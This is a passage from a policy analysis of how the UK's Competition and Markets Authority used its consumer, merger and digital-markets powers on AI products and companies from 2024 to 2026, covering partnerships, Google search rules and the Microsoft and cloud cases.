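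The answer stayed much the same after the change of government in July 2024. In a Lords debate on the report that November, the Labour minister Lord Vallance again pointed to the CMA's new powers, according to Parallel Parliament's *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)* (2024). In April 2026 a peer asked what ministers were doing to ensure fair competition as digital platforms added AI tools. Baroness Lloyd replied that the CMA was responsible for assessing and addressing competition in digital markets, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

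### What became of the promised publications

In the strategic update, the CMA promised a paper on AI chips, research on consumers, a joint statement with the ICO and a further update on foundation models in autumn 2024.

The consumer research appeared in two parts. The FCA and the CMA commissioned the first report, which the DRCF published on 9 July 2024 as *Consumer use and understanding of Generative AI*. In its announcement, *New report on consumer use and understanding of generative AI*, the DRCF said people use shortcuts, such as whether the provider is well known, to decide whether to trust an AI tool. This could make it harder for a new company to compete, even with a more accurate product. Warnings can also make consumers feel more responsible for what goes wrong, although they expect the organisations using AI to be accountable.

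The second report, Thinks Insight & Strategy's *Understanding Consumer Use of Generative AI* (April 2025), describes an online survey of 4,000 people conducted in January 2025. The survey found that 35% had knowingly used generative AI and another 40% had used it without realising, mostly through AI summaries in search results. People who do not know they are using AI have less reason to check its answers, which supports the CMA's emphasis on transparency.

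About a third of users had noticed problems such as missing or inaccurate information. One in ten of those, or roughly 3% of all users, reported harm such as fraud or a mistake at work. These figures are self-reported, so they exclude errors that users didn't notice. A third of those surveyed thought the UK had no regulation of generative AI. When Thinks Insight & Strategy described cases in which an AI error cost someone money, few people expected compensation to be available.

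The joint statement with the ICO was an article by an executive from each regulator, published on 25 March 2025. In *Harnessing Innovation and Growth Opportunities from AI Foundation Models*, Almond and Hayter (2025) addressed a belief among some businesses that the regulators preferred either open models, whose key components anyone can view and modify, or closed ones. They said that neither regulator had a preference, provided that developers complied with the law.

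Open and closed models need different safeguards. The developer of an open model loses direct control after release, so it may rely on licence terms to prevent misuse of personal data, but it must show that these work in practice. The developer of a closed model can monitor use through its own systems, but has to tell its business customers enough about the model and its training data. Almond and Hayter also warned companies not to use an overly strict interpretation of data protection law as an excuse for keeping data from competitors. The article was useful on open and closed models, but had less on how consumer law applies to AI products.

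The chips paper and the autumn update do not seem to have appeared. In December 2025 the CMA's page for the review still listed nothing after the technical report of 16 April 2024. But the page is not a complete record of the CMA's work on AI. It omits the joint article with the ICO and a July 2024 statement on competition in generative AI, which the CMA issued with the European Commission, the US Department of Justice and the US Federal Trade Commission, as JD Supra's *The UK’s CMA and AI Foundation Models* (2024) reported.

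By then the CMA said only that it "may publish further AI updates externally from time to time". It said it was still monitoring AI markets and using what it learned across its work. Without the autumn update, companies and the public had no follow-up report on whether the three risks had grown or whether developers were following the six principles.

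## How has the CMA applied its powers to AI products and companies?

In May 2024, less than a month after the CMA published its strategic update, Parliament passed the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act (DMCC Act), which gave the CMA two powers that matter for AI.

Since 6 April 2025 the CMA has been able to decide for itself whether a business has broken consumer law, instead of having to persuade a court. It can fine the business up to 10% of its global turnover and order it to compensate customers, according to Slaughter and May's *CMA investigates Microsoft over marketing of subscription plans*.

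Since 1 January 2025 the CMA has also been able to write rules for the largest technology companies. It must first designate a company as having strategic market status (SMS), which means that the company has substantial, entrenched market power and a position of strategic significance in a particular digital activity. The CMA can then impose conduct requirements that apply only to that company, and fine it up to 10% of its worldwide turnover for breaking one. Designation does not imply wrongdoing, so the CMA can act without first proving a breach of competition law.

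Every conduct requirement must serve at least one of three objectives in the Act: fair dealing, open choices, or trust and transparency. Their wording is close to some of the government's five principles, but only the objectives have legal force.

### Consumer law and AI agents

In the strategic update the CMA had said only that it might write guidance on consumer law. In 2026 it published *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents*. The guidance creates no new duties. The CMA holds that a business must give customers fair terms and clear information that does not mislead or leave out anything important, whether a person or an AI agent serves them. If a shop's agent wrongly tells a customer that she cannot return a faulty kettle for a refund, the shop cannot blame its software, a principle the CMA had stated in 2023. *Direct consumer enforcement* (Cochrane, 2026) similarly reports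 that the CMA expects businesses that deploy AI to be accountable to consumers, and that new technology does not change their duty to comply.

Meta launched Muse, a personal AI agent, in the UK on 24 November 2026. The same day, the CMA (2026) issued a statement with more detail on what companies that supply such agents to the public should do. They should tell people about an agent's risks and limits at sign-up. While using the agent, people need to understand what may happen if they give it more access to their information or more freedom to act, and they must be able to control both easily. The terms and conditions must match the advertising and contain no surprises about who is responsible when something goes wrong. For example, a company that advertised an agent as always asking before it spends money could hardly rely on a clause making users pay for purchases the agent made without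 asking.

The CMA also said that suppliers must put customers' safety and security at the heart of design. This demand is broader than its 2023 response to the White Paper would suggest, as the CMA then described its interest in safety as narrow. But the legal basis is still consumer law. By "principles", the statement means consumer law's requirements of fairness and good faith, and it does not cite the government's five AI principles.

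Meta had told the CMA about the launch several weeks earlier, and after discussions it changed its terms to make them fairer. The CMA did not say which terms changed, so outsiders cannot judge how much the regulator achieved. The CMA is still talking to Meta and has asked the public to report problems with Muse and other agents. It also advised people to check their settings and perhaps start with a low level of autonomy. This advice is sensible, but it makes people who have never used an agent partly responsible for managing a very new product.

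By October 2026 the CMA had opened 20 investigations under its new consumer powers. Cochrane named only one in her account of the CMA's work on AI, an investigation of Microsoft that opened in July. Microsoft had changed its Microsoft 365 Personal and Family subscriptions and added features including Copilot. According to the *Microsoft consumer protection enforcement case* page, the CMA is investigating whether Microsoft misled customers before renewal about their options and the difference in cost. The CMA has made no finding.

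The case is about AI only in a limited sense. The CMA is examining how Microsoft sold a subscription that includes Copilot, not whether Copilot gives accurate answers or treats users fairly. The CMA could have brought much the same case if Microsoft had added storage instead of AI.

### Partnerships with AI developers

In April 2024 the CMA warned that large companies could use partnerships to gain influence over AI developers. It reviewed five deals under the Enterprise Act 2002, the main law on mergers, and blocked none of them.

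The CMA can investigate a deal as a merger only if one company gains at least "material influence" over another, which means enough sway over its policy to affect its behaviour in the market. The deal must also be big enough, which at the time meant that either the target had UK turnover above £70 million or the deal created or increased a share of at least 25% in the supply of some product or service in the UK. The CMA would consider whether a deal could substantially lessen competition only if the deal passed these tests.

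| Deal | CMA's decision | What decided it |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Mistral AI | Outside merger law (May 2024) | Microsoft's small investment did not give it material influence |
| Microsoft and Inflection AI | Cleared (September 2024) | The deal counted as a merger, but Inflection was too weak a competitor for it to cause concern |
| Amazon and Anthropic | Outside merger law (September 2024) | The deal met neither the turnover test nor the share of supply test |
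| Google and Anthropic | Outside merger law (November 2024) | Google had not gained material influence |
| Microsoft and OpenAI | Outside merger law (March 2025) | Microsoft's influence had not grown into control |

OpenAI was the hardest case. The CMA found that Microsoft had held material influence over OpenAI since first investing in 2019. But the CMA normally has only four months to act after a deal is completed and made public, so it was years too late to review that investment. It could step in only if Microsoft had since gained a higher level of control. The CMA opened its review in December 2023, soon after OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and then took him back with Microsoft's support. Fifteen months later, it decided that Microsoft still did not control OpenAI's commercial policy. Joel Bamford, who led the CMA's merger work, warned against reading the decision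 as a clean bill of health for the partnership.

The Inflection decision shows that merger law can apply even when one company does not buy another. Microsoft hired nearly all of Inflection's team, including its co-founder Mustafa Suleyman, and took a licence to its technology. The CMA treated this as a merger because Microsoft had in substance acquired a business.

Merger law covers some deals that do not look like takeovers, but it can miss a partnership that builds up gradually or involves a young developer with few UK sales. In four of the five cases, the CMA did not get as far as assessing harm to competition. The DMCC Act has since partly closed this gap. Since January 2025, the CMA has been able to review a deal if one party has UK turnover above £350 million and at least a 33% share of supply, provided the other has a link to the UK. This could cover a deal like Amazon's even if the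 developer is small, but the CMA would still have to show material influence. None of these tests includes the framework's five principles.

### Google search

The CMA has gone furthest with Google, which it designated as having strategic market status (SMS) in general search on 10 October 2025. Google handles more than 90% of general searches in the UK, and over 200,000 UK firms spent more than £10 billion on its search advertising in a year, according to the CMA's *Improving the way Google delivers search services in the UK* (2026).

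The designation includes AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that appear above search results, and AI Mode, which answers questions in a conversation. It excludes the Gemini assistant, which the CMA treats as separate from general search.

These features created a particular problem for publishers. Google's software visits their web pages to list them in search results, and Google could also use what it collected for AI. A newspaper that blocked these visits would disappear from the results and lose readers. If it allowed them, Google might use its articles to write a summary that gave people less reason to visit the newspaper's site.

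The CMA imposed its first conduct requirement on 3 June 2026, which its *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026) explains. Google must let publishers withhold their content from its AI while staying in ordinary search results, and must not push them down the rankings for doing so. The control covers training, including the "fine-tuning" that adapts a model to a task, and "grounding", where a model looks up web pages to answer a question. It also covers Google's use of search content in products such as Gemini, even though Gemini is outside the designation.

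Google must also:

- explain how it uses publishers' content in its AI;
- give publishers figures on how users engage with their content in AI search features;
- take reasonable steps to credit sources clearly and accurately in AI answers, with a clear way for users to reach them.

The CMA had not proposed a control over fine-tuning for AI search features, but added one after publishers argued during consultation that Google could use fine-tuning to get around their refusal. Google objected to letting publishers opt out page by page, arguing in part that it would have to keep revisiting sites. The CMA saw no evidence of this and kept the rule, but it rejected separate controls for AI Overviews and AI Mode as too complicated. Google also does not have to remove content it has already used in training, and may still obtain withheld articles through open-source datasets.

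The larger weakness is publishers' lack of bargaining power. Some told the CMA that AI Overviews were so prominent that they could not realistically opt out. A right to refuse may do little for these publishers without rules on payment, which the CMA has not set. It has said it will bring forward further measures if needed to ensure a "fair exchange of value". Google has nine months to comply in full, until early March 2027, so it is too early to know whether publishers will get better deals.

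Google complained that it could face heavier restrictions than its AI rivals. That is true, and it follows from the Act's design. The CMA was dealing with Google's power in search, which other AI developers that collect the same articles do not have. A newspaper worried about AI companies in general would have to rely on copyright law, on which the government was still developing policy.

In the decision, the CMA based the requirement on two of the Act's objectives, "fair dealing" and "trust and transparency", and on the Act's list of permitted types of rule. It did not cite the five principles when explaining the legal basis, although the rule also serves the government's transparency principle by making Google credit its sources and explain how it uses content.

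Two more requirements followed on 17 June 2026. Google must rank ordinary search results by objective, non-discriminatory criteria, and the CMA's *Google search fair ranking conduct requirement* (2026) extends this to AI features. Google is also legally required to offer its existing tool for letting users move their data elsewhere.

In September the CMA (2026) proposed that people using Android phones or the Chrome browser should be able to choose an AI assistant, such as ChatGPT, as their default search service. Google would have to offer the choice at first use and prompt people again every year. Any provider listed as an option would have to credit publishers fairly, which would extend the attribution rule to companies that the CMA has not designated. The CMA expected to decide by the end of 2026.

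### Cloud services and Microsoft's business software

Control of inputs such as cloud computing power was one of the CMA's three main concerns about foundation models. Its market investigation into cloud services, completed in July 2025, found that Amazon and Microsoft had significant market power. Customers faced "egress fees" for moving data out and technical obstacles to using several providers together. The CMA was also concerned that Microsoft's licensing terms made it harder for other cloud companies to compete for customers who needed Microsoft software.

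The investigation team could have ordered remedies but instead recommended that the CMA's board consider SMS investigations of both companies. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) criticised this plan while it was still provisional, arguing that the CMA could impose binding remedies within six months under its older powers, whereas the SMS route might leave the harm from Microsoft's licensing unaddressed until 2027 or later.

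On 31 March 2026 the CMA's board decided not to prioritise strategic market status (SMS) investigations into cloud services. It accepted voluntary steps by Amazon and Microsoft on egress fees and technical compatibility, and instead announced an investigation of Microsoft's business software, which it said could also deal with the licensing problem. Macfarlanes' *CMA decision to shelve cloud services SMS investigations raises questions* described the decision as a surprise and asked whether the CMA was under-using its new powers. That criticism has held up well. In October the CMA thought the companies could do more, according to its *Business software and cloud services* (2026) page, and in November it began gathering more evidence from developers. Voluntary steps can bring results sooner than a legal process, but the CMA cannot fine a company for abandoning them, as it could for breaking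 a conduct requirement.

The CMA began the software investigation under the DMCC Act on 14 May 2026 and proposed to designate Microsoft on 16 October. Woollacott (2026) reported in *Microsoft’s business software practices under scrutiny by UK markets regulator* that the proposal covers personal computer operating systems, productivity software such as Word and Excel, security software, server operating systems and databases. The CMA attributed Microsoft's strength to the barriers customers face when they try to switch.

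Microsoft builds Copilot into its office programs, so a company that wants a different AI assistant may find that the alternative works less well with Word or Teams, or that it is paying for two assistants because its Microsoft package already includes one. An anonymous provider of AI services (2026) supported the CMA's lines of investigation and pointed out that some Microsoft licences come with free access to Copilot Chat. Microsoft rejects the CMA's proposal. Ingham (2026), in *Microsoft faces tougher UK oversight under CMA proposal*, quoted the company as saying that all its products, including Copilot, are "open and interoperable" and that customers can use them alongside competing services.

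On 2 December the CMA published the responses to its consultation as an "outcome", but it has yet to make a decision, which is due by 13 February 2027, according to its *Proposed decision* (2026) page. Copilot's rivals therefore have no new rights yet. Designation alone would not give them any, because the CMA would still have to consult on each conduct requirement and show that it was proportionate. The CMA plans to gather more evidence on bundling and on whether rivals can compete on equal terms. Google's first conduct requirement came almost eight months after its designation, and Google had up to nine more months to comply. On the same timetable, Microsoft might not have to comply fully with a rule on Copilot until the summer of 2028.

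The CMA justified both the cloud package and the software case as ways to increase competition and choice. It did not cite the five principles in its March announcement of the package or on its page for the Microsoft investigation.

### The government's push for growth

While the CMA was learning to use these powers, ministers were pressing it to do more for economic growth. In January 2025 they replaced its chair, Marcus Bokkerink, with Doug Gurr, a former head of Amazon's UK business, initially as interim chair. In May they issued a new strategic steer, a statement of the government's priorities for the CMA. It asked the CMA to put growth and investment at the centre of its work, to act quickly, predictably and proportionately, and to consider whether authorities abroad had already dealt with a problem. The steer is not binding, and ministers cannot use it to dictate the result of a case.

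The government argues that slow or unpredictable intervention discourages companies from investing in the UK. This is a reasonable concern about AI, where a start-up may need money and computing power from the companies the CMA is watching. The CMA also cannot investigate everything, and elected ministers have a good claim to influence its general priorities.

Critics replied that competition is a source of growth, and that a regulator may hesitate to confront a large investor if ministers remove a chair they consider too unhelpful to business. They also objected to Gurr's background at a company under investigation. When the CMA closed its OpenAI review in March 2025, Rosa Curling of the campaign group Foxglove noted that the review had taken more than a year and then ended within weeks of his arrival. The timing alone proves little, because the decision depended on whether Microsoft had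 gained control of OpenAI. The CMA had also found that three other AI partnerships fell outside merger law before Gurr became chair.

The cloud decision more strongly suggests that the steer influenced the CMA. The CMA said it aimed to have the greatest possible impact "as quickly and proportionately as possible", which is close to what the steer had asked for, but similar wording does not prove that the steer changed the outcome. Amazon benefited by avoiding an SMS investigation, but Gurr had recused himself from the decision. In February 2026, the CMA also accepted voluntary commitments from Apple and Google on their app stores, as Steptoe's *The tiger awakes* records, although it could have sought binding rules.

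Yet the CMA has also overruled Google on several points and proposed to designate Microsoft against the company's wishes, so it is clearly still confronting large technology companies. Its preference for voluntary commitments may reflect political pressure or a judgement that they work faster. The public record does not show which, partly because investigations the CMA decides not to open leave much less evidence than those it opens.
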